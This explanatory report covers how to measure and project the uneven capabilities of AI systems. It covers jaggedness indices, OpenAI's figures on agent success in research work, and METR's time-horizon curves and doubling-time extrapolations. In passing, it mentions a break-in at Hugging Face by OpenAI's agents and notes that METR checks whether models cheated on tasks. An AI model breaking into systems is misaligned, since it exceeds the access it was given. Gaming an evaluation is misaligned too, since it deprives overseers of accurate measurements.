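# Projecting the uneven capabilities of future AI systems, from benchmark results to long and multi-step work

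## What is a capability profile, and what does it take to project one?

A capability profile is a record of how well an AI system performs on each of many kinds of task, such as proving theorems, reading charts, fixing software or planning a budget. An overall score combines the same results into one number. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and other data and then answer questions, write programs or operate other software on request. People's abilities are uneven too, but employers have enough experience with other people to infer many of a person's abilities from a few. For example, an accountant who can work out the accounts of a complicated merger will presumably also notice a duplicate invoice. Similar guesses about AI systems often fail. Researchers call a profile *jagged* when performance differs sharply between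 tasks that people find about equally hard.

Projecting a capability profile means predicting which kinds of work AI systems will handle at some later date and which they will still do badly.

### Why one score is not enough

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out how to build a profile. One begins by choosing its rows. They can be cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks for which people actually use the system. The choice matters, since a weakness that falls between the rows never shows up. The results then need a common unit, and Morris and colleagues use distance from human performance:

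z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, so a z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. z is capped at a limit, for instance 3 in either direction, so that a single hugely superhuman result cannot outweigh the rest.

Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, human contestants averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20, a z of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, a z of −1.02. The two z values average 0.49, which is moderately above the human mean, even though the model was at about the top 3% of the human range in mathematics and the bottom 16% in visual puzzles.

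Morris and colleagues measure unevenness as the standard deviation of the z values across the profile. Here it is 1.50; for a model with a z value of 0.49 on both tests, it would be zero. The successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z values of 2.29 and 0.47, so its average rose to 1.38 while its unevenness fell to 0.91, mainly because it had improved so much at the puzzles. These numbers illustrate the method rather than establish a finding about Gemini, because they come from only two tests, which use different human comparison groups (experts for the mathematics, people in general for the puzzles).

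Everyday examples illustrate the same point. ShellBench, a benchmark of personal errands involving email, calendars and receipts, tested leading AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reports that feedback from others was also mostly negative.

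There is also a statistical reason to distrust the single score, which is that any average depends on its weights. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 30% of scheduling tasks. On a test with four coding tasks for every scheduling task, it would score 78%. In an office with four scheduling tasks for every coding task, the same system would succeed 42% of the time. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model of this gap, treats it as predictable: an organisation does worse than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it needs most often are the ones the system handles worst. A system that performed equally well on every task would have no such gap, whatever the weights.

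### Where the "jagged frontier" comes from

The phrase dates from September 2023, when Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* as a working paper. The journal *Organization Science* published the article in March 2026. In a field experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief lesson in writing prompts.

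One assignment was to develop a new product and plan its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% better, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026). The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required consultants to interpret spreadsheets in light of subtle clues in interview notes. The right answer was reached by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the lesson. The model processed the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow the model.

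Both assignments resembled the consultants' ordinary work. The frontier is therefore described as jagged, because tasks that are similarly difficult for a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Two assignments are too few to map that frontier, and the experiment measured people working with a model rather than the model alone. GPT-4's specific weaknesses are now out of date, but the experiment's lasting finding is that experienced professionals with a financial stake in their answers did not reliably notice which side of the frontier they were on.

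As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning takes a machine relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which is effortless for people, takes a great deal.

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, has updated the idea in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. *The Shape of AI* contrasts AI's skill at very hard mathematics with its failure at running a vending machine. In the later *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he writes that the unevenness no longer consists of simple errors, and the gaps he describes are mostly in taste and judgment. A profile can therefore stay jagged while its weak points change.

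### The basic terms

Most entries in a profile come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems. Once the best systems solve nearly all the tasks, their scores are too close to tell them apart, which researchers call saturation. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had a similar difficulty. The title of its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

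A language model can answer an exam question in one reply, but longer work takes an agent, which is a model that uses tools and receives the results in a loop until it judges the task finished. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold, or harness. Strictly speaking, an agent's profile belongs to the model and scaffold together, because the scaffold can change the results a good deal. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi but lower in Claude Code, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code.

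Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Scoring is easy for a verifiable task, one whose result a person or a program can check quickly and easily, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. It is much harder for a judgment task, where the quality of the result is difficult to check or becomes clear only later, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where automatic checking is possible, and is harder to apply elsewhere. The same article gives an example of a judgment task from METR's tests, in which the model must design a new evaluation for AI systems and METR's researchers score the design.

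METR also supplies the most widely used measure of difficulty, task length, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. An agent may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, or spend a day failing at it. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a four-hour horizon at 50% may still fail at some three-hour tasks, and may not be able to run unattended for four hours.

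### What a projection has to specify

In the claim that AI will do week-long software tasks by 2028, "week-long" has a settled meaning, about forty hours of a skilled programmer's work, but almost everything else is open. A complete projection would have to specify the kind of task, the success rate required, the budget, the amount of human help, and the date.

The term "software tasks" covers very different kinds of work. Rewriting a program in another language, with a full set of tests to check that the new version behaves like the old one, can take a week, and so can deciding which of a product's features to drop. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, similarly contrasts adapting a small, old language model with juggling five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. A projection that is accurate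 for well-defined tasks may be off by years for poorly defined ones.

The success rate a system needs depends on how easy its failures are to spot and how much damage they do. A system that works half the time is valuable if the user can easily spot bad attempts and try again, but close to useless if failures are hard to spot or do damage. Success on one attempt is also weak evidence of consistency. ShellBench's testers ran every task three times under identical conditions, and even the top-scoring model succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If attempts were independent, a system with an 80% chance of success on each would succeed three times in a row about 51% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would do so about 12% of the time.

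Budget covers money, computing power and the number of attempts. Mowshowitz observes that on most of the charts OpenAI published with its 6.2 models, Anthropic's best scores are similar to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a far lower price. OpenAI chose the charts, so the real difference may be smaller. Budget still matters, because "can do it" may mean at any cost or for less than a programmer's weekly pay, and the second could come considerably later.

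Human help is the easiest of the five to leave out, because a demonstration rarely shows it. Epoch AI rates tasks on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects. Press reports could describe any of the top three levels as "AI did it". OpenAI is more careful. It uses the term "automated research intern", announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, some of them several days long, under human direction. Human help can also be easy to overlook when it comes at the end of a job, as checking does. Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2 produced a 182-page research paper for less than an hour of his own time, but nobody,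 including him, has fully checked it.

A projection also needs a date and a statement of what will have happened by then. A laboratory may have a capability months before customers do, and customers may take years to rely on it. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. The date also needs a probability, because "by 2028" may mean an even chance or near certainty.

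Under the generous choices, the claim is that before the end of 2028, some unreleased model with an unlimited budget and an engineer to help when it gets stuck will finish half of a set of week-long programming tasks that come with their own tests. Under the strict choices, the claim is that by January 1, 2028, a model anyone can pay to use will complete 95% of a company's actual week-long projects, unsupervised, for less than the company pays its programmers. A person can consistently think the first version very likely and the second very unlikely.

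Policy advice can also be loosely worded. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to revisit their longer-term assumptions once AI systems can autonomously complete "multiweek software engineering projects". This threshold specifies a kind of task and excludes human help, but it doesn't include a success rate or a budget, so two officials looking at the same evidence could disagree about whether it had been met.

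### Four ways to project

The methods for filling in such a claim fall into four families.

- **Extrapolating a trend:** the forecaster plots a measure such as the best time horizon against the calendar and extends the line.
- **Predicting tasks from a general score:** the forecaster projects one number per model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI estimates jointly from many benchmarks, and works out from it how a model should do on a particular task.
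- **Reasoning from features of tasks:** the forecaster asks which properties make work easy or hard for AI, such as whether a program can check the result, and judges from them what will come early or late.
- **Asking forecasters:** researchers survey experts, or collect the predictions of large groups on forecasting platforms and markets.

Epoch AI describes trend extrapolation as the main method of AI forecasting and says it works surprisingly well. But it objects that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, which leaves out much of the work they care about. With a detailed list of the tasks in a job, such as Epoch AI's list of over sixty tasks in AI research, forecasters can at least see which parts of the job a rising trend covers.

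Sarma and colleagues sort the field somewhat differently because they want to predict when artificial general intelligence will arrive, by which they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They put models that project from the growth of computing power in a separate category. Those models suit a question about a single threshold, but projecting a profile also requires another method, because nobody can tell from an amount of computing power whether a system can run a vending machine.

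## How uneven are AI systems' abilities today?

All four methods start from a record of what AI systems can do now. One of the more detailed records is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, released on November 18, 2026, which estimates how often coding agents finish the jobs that the company's research staff give them. Coding agents mainly write and run programs, but OpenAI's researchers also use them to monitor experiments, analyse results and report findings.

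### What OpenAI counted

The tasks are real work, so they have no answer key. OpenAI explained its general approach in September, in the post announcing its "research intern". An AI classifier, itself a kind of agent, judged whether agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would have taken a person. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its trend chart omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

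The September figures include successes in which a person helped the agent. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. OpenAI also updated its method for the comparison between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two sets of figures may differ in other ways.

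On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October, the agents still failed or needed help more than half the time in both groups. When an agent needed help, a single remark from a researcher may have been enough to get a good result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's figures fall far short of what extrapolated benchmark trends imply.

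### From 79% to 25%

OpenAI also broke down the success rates by kind of work, using tasks from August 1 to October 18. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for three broad categories. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds rates for two specific tasks: answering technical questions and building environments.

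| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

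Monitoring a training run means watching a model for problems while it learns. An environment is a practice setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The two figures from iXBT are the least certain, because the article misreports another part of OpenAI's announcement. It attributes a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to Hugging Face's own agents, when the agents were OpenAI's.

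The lowest rate in the table is for a kind of coding, even though people often name coding as what AI does best. A profile with a single row for "software" or "AI research" would have hidden this. All the rates come from the same workplace, so differences between companies' staff can't explain the spread.

Task length may explain part of the 54-point gap, if monitoring jobs are usually short and serving-code jobs usually long. But in October the success rate was only 11 points lower for tasks of four to eight hours than for tasks of two to four hours, so the two kinds of job would have to differ greatly in length to produce the whole gap.

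The table also has no row for deciding what to research. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output in September by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. The November report relies on interviews for this part of the work, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers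 in post-training (the later stage, which shapes a model's behaviour) and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

Interviewees complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that someone has to review closely. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work may contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Even so, staff want these agents. In a survey of 101 people that posed hypothetical trades, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power.

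Actual use is better evidence. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

### Who chose the tasks, and who marked them

The 46% success rate covers only the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff chose to hand over to AI, and there is no success rate for the rest. Staff may hand over only what they expect to go well, which would make agents look more capable than they are. Or they may try hopeless tasks because another attempt takes so little of their time, which would make agents look less capable.

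The mix of delegated tasks also changes over time, which can change the overall success rate even if agents' abilities stay the same. Suppose agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs. If one job in ten is monitoring, their overall success rate is about 30%. If four in ten are monitoring, it is about 47%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, agent use grew in every category of research work, but OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring for their notable increases, and those two tasks have the highest success rates in the table.

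OpenAI's researchers have also begun to delegate longer and more high-level tasks, which pushes the total down. Codex users in general are doing the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Sorting tasks into bands by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved, and OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may account for part of it.

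Better models probably still account for a good deal of the rise, because OpenAI's models have also improved on benchmarks, where staff don't choose the tasks from day to day. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from public and internal tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The 2.4-point difference between these yearly increases means little, because the two indices use different tests and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version.

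The uncertain outcomes are a further problem if the November method excludes them, as the September method did. If 40 of 100 tasks have unclear results and 30 of the other 60 succeed, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The excluded tasks are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a program's crash is obvious immediately but a flaw in a plan for an experiment may go unnoticed for months. The reported rates are therefore probably more accurate for tasks with easily checked results than for tasks that require judgment.

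OpenAI also sells the agents it is assessing, holds the data and sets the definitions. It published some unflattering numbers, which counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot check them against the sessions. Outside checks at other laboratories have had limits too. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic assessing how much the company's development had sped up, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026).

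Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The Rundown AI points out that this measure differs from OpenAI's. Anthropic counts a share of all its research and development, weighted by the human time each task takes, while OpenAI counts successes among delegated tasks. If staff delegated a tenth of their work and agents finished half of that, a measure like OpenAI's would give 50%, although agents had done only 5% of the total. Anthropic also relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

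The spread between kinds of work is, on balance, stronger evidence than the rise over time. It comes from a single eleven-week period, so a gradual change in delegation since March cannot have produced it. Researchers could still be more selective when delegating monitoring jobs than when delegating serving-code jobs, but that difference would have to be very large to account for 54 points.

### Results from other fields

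OpenAI's table covers one occupation at one company. Published results from other fields differ even more.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a household robotics figure from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Its mathematics result comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* gives scores for Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking and security tasks, and for MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

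| Field | Measure | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Share of Cybench tasks solved | 93% | early 2026 | VentureBeat |
| Mathematics | Olympiad points, out of 42 | 35 (Google's Gemini Deep Think) | 2025 | Margondai and colleagues |
| Machine-learning engineering | Score on MLE-bench | about 65% | early 2026 | VentureBeat |
| Household robotics | Share of real household tasks completed | 12% | 2026 | Margondai and colleagues |

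The scores for software and mathematics are old for this field and probably understate the best systems now. They also rose very quickly; the MLE-bench score was 17% in 2024. In mathematics, OpenAI has moved on to research problems, which have no answer key. In October 2026 it released a collection of results from an internal model, including computer-checkable formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Finding mistakes is a large part of this kind of work, and contest scores can't measure it.

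Margondai and colleagues warn that scores like these can be compared only within a row. AI earned 83% of the available points at the Olympiad and solved 93% of the cybersecurity tasks, but this doesn't mean it is worse at mathematics than at cybersecurity. Olympiad problems are meant to be too hard for most of the talented students who attempt them, and the organisers certified the AI's score of 35 points as gold-medal standard. Most adults can do the household tasks, so Margondai and colleagues set the human score for them at 100% without testing people.

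The rows also describe different systems, so the table shows unevenness across the field rather than within any one system. The model that won gold at the Olympiad does not control a robot, and a robot can fail to load a dishwasher because its gripper slips, even if its software chose the right movement. Still, the best systems match excellent students at one of the hardest school contests, while robots fail at most of the chores those students could do at home.

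### Putting a number on jaggedness

To put such rows on one scale, Morris and colleagues use the z values described earlier, and they call the standard deviation of those values the jaggedness index:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the model's z value on task i after capping, and z̄ is the average of those values. If the cap is 3, the largest possible J is 3, which occurs when half the values are +3 and half are −3.

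The index would be a poor measure of household robots. Suppose people complete 98% of household tasks, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A robot that completes 12% has a z of −43, which the cap raises to −3. A robot that completes 80% has a z of −9, which also becomes −3. The index would show no change, although the second robot might be worth buying and the first would not. Morris and colleagues also suggest a version based on medians, which extreme values affect less, but buyers often need to know about extreme weaknesses.

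J also depends on how finely the researcher divides the rows. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro example, z values of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual puzzles gave a J of 1.50. If a researcher split mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory, and the model scored 1.99 in each, J would fall to 1.30. The model would look smoother only because mathematics filled three of the four rows.

Morris and colleagues note that a profile whose rows come from what people actually use AI for is likely to be unstable, because the economic value of tasks changes. OpenAI's figures have a similar problem, since the mix of delegated tasks shifts. Morris and colleagues also distinguish the jaggedness that benchmarks measure from the jaggedness that users experience, which depends on how well people write their requests and on the software around the model. OpenAI's researchers are expert users with internal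 tools, so a small company that gave the same models the same jobs might see quite different success rates.

A more basic objection, which Morris and colleagues concede, is that jaggedness is relative to people. They call it "inherently anthropocentric" because an AI system looks jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Human abilities are uneven too, since nearly everyone can pick out a friend in a crowd but almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. A z value treats this uneven human pattern as the flat baseline, but people would look jagged if the baseline were a pocket calculator.

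J depends on which group of people the model is compared with. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics result compares it with contestants in a competition. If it were compared with adults in general, most of whom could answer few, if any, of the questions, its z would almost certainly reach the cap of 3, and J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model. If no person can do a task, the human scores have no spread and the formula can't be used.

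The measure is still useful, because an employer deciding which work to hand to an AI system needs to compare it with the people who do that work now. But a low point in the profile may reflect an unusual human strength as much as a defect in the model.

It also affects how to read OpenAI's results. The gap between 79% and 25% is jagged, in the sense defined earlier, only if people find monitoring and serving code about equally hard. If human engineers also make most of their mistakes in serving code, much of the gap is ordinary difficulty. OpenAI could find out by having engineers attempt a sample of the same jobs and grading their work in the same way.

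## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured and extrapolated?

OpenAI sorted its agents' jobs by how long each would have taken a person, but the jobs changed from month to month. METR's time horizon also measures tasks by how long they take a person, but it uses the same set of tasks for every model, so a forecaster can draw a line through several years of results and extend it. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calls their chart the most famous in AI.

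### Tasks, people and runs

The 2025 paper covered models from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs in one go. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude. The easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The problems in RE-Bench are much harder, and METR designed them so that most experts can make progress in a full eight hours. The third set, HCAST, supplied all 73 tasks that METR added in January 2026. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

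Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest tasks. The program has to process payments from different time zones and in different currencies, match related payments and avoid counting any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

Each task is a single, self-contained piece of work whose result a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them among themselves. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

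METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task usually gets about four attempts, and METR combines the times of the successful ones with a geometric mean, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task length is four hours, rather than the five an ordinary average would give. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for each.

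The professionals start each task unfamiliar with the project, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

When a new model comes out, METR's staff first try it on a small practice set, choose a scaffold and fix any failures that have nothing to do with ability. The model then attempts every task in the main set six times. Staff check whether it had enough computing budget and whether it cheated, and they correct the scores where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models.

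### The curve and its horizons

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- P is the predicted chance that the model completes a task.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- b sets how steeply success falls each time the length doubles.

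The fitting procedure picks the h and b that best match the model's record of passes and failures, giving less weight to large families of similar tasks. When t equals h, the expression inside exp is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

Suppose h is four hours and b is 0.6. The model then has a 92% chance on a 15-minute task, 77% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

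t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

With these numbers it is 48 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The same two fitted numbers therefore determine both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. If the model's successor does better on very long tasks, h might rise to six hours while the curve flattens and b falls to 0.4. Its 80% horizon would then drop to 33 minutes, even if it had got no worse at short tasks. One of the 2025 paper's main authors admits this weakness in a note on METR's site, adding that a more flexible curve would be better but that the suite has too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters.

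The same shortage rules out measuring a 99% horizon, which would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every length range, with almost none of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

A 50% success rate largely reflects a mix of tasks a system consistently completes and tasks it consistently fails, rather than an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of system-task pairs, every run ended the same way, whereas the fitted curves would imply about 60% if runs were independent. Rerunning an agent on a task it has just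 failed therefore helps less than its success rate suggests.

The last step is the trend. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line through the models that were the best of their time:

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + m/D

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start of the line, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it does not force the points to rise steadily.

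### From March 2025 to November 2026

The original paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 models. The table gives the 50% horizons of five of them in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

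| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so the current values differ somewhat from these.

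Every new value is within the old confidence interval, but the old models moved down and the new ones moved up, which made the line steeper. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the original tasks showed 5.7 doublings and the new ones 6.5. The estimated doubling time depends even more on where the line starts:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
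| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new figure for the whole period reuses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it says the exercise showed how important it is to define which tasks a suite should represent. The 89-day figure needs the most caution because it covers the shortest period and the fewest models.

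By then the best models were close to exceeding what the test could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, 2026, an update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the new long tasks would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as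 GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

They are plausible, but the earlier measurements are too imprecise to confirm them. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February. If the work week GPT-6 Astra reached in September is 40 hours, that amounts to 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from 5 hours, the doubling time would be just over two months, and starting from 66 hours, there would have been no growth. The new tasks also differ from the old ones, which could account for part of any change.

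A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about Time Horizon 1.1, also finds that pace, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. This is presumably because a small budget can grow tenfold in a year far more easily than a large one. If the 3.6-month estimate is right, the slowdown had not begun by November.

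### Two years from a 16-hour horizon

Extending the line takes one formula. From a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon after 24 months is

h = 16 × 2^(24/D)

where D is again the doubling time in months. Sixteen hours is a reasonable place to start because it is the limit of what METR considered reliable in May. The last column below converts hours into months of full-time work at METR's rate of 167 hours a month.

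| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years | Months of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 170 hours | 1 |
| 4 months | 6 | about 1,000 hours | 6 |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 1,600 hours | 10 |
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 4,700 hours | 28 |

All four doubling times come from METR's data or reports of it, yet the longest horizon they produce is 27 times the shortest. Even shortening the doubling time from 4 to 3.6 months adds 600 hours to the projected horizon.

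An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon today were 8 hours instead of 16, every later date on the line would slip by one doubling time, which is three to seven months here. Over two years, a forecaster therefore gains more from knowing the doubling time than from knowing any particular model's horizon. The METR note likewise describes the slope of the long-run trend, and the date when it reaches one month of work, as the paper's most important results. That date was 2030, but a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach one month of work in the middle of 2027.

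### Errors in the human times

The most direct criticism, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that the human times defining the scale come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's own peers. Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. The sample is certainly small. Four attempts per task is typical, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

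The people are also unusual, since most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. An average programmer might need longer, which would make the tasks longer and the models' horizons higher. According to the METR note, top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster, as would people who knew the project. Using either group would lower the horizons. The bias could therefore run in either direction, depending on whom the reader compares the models with.

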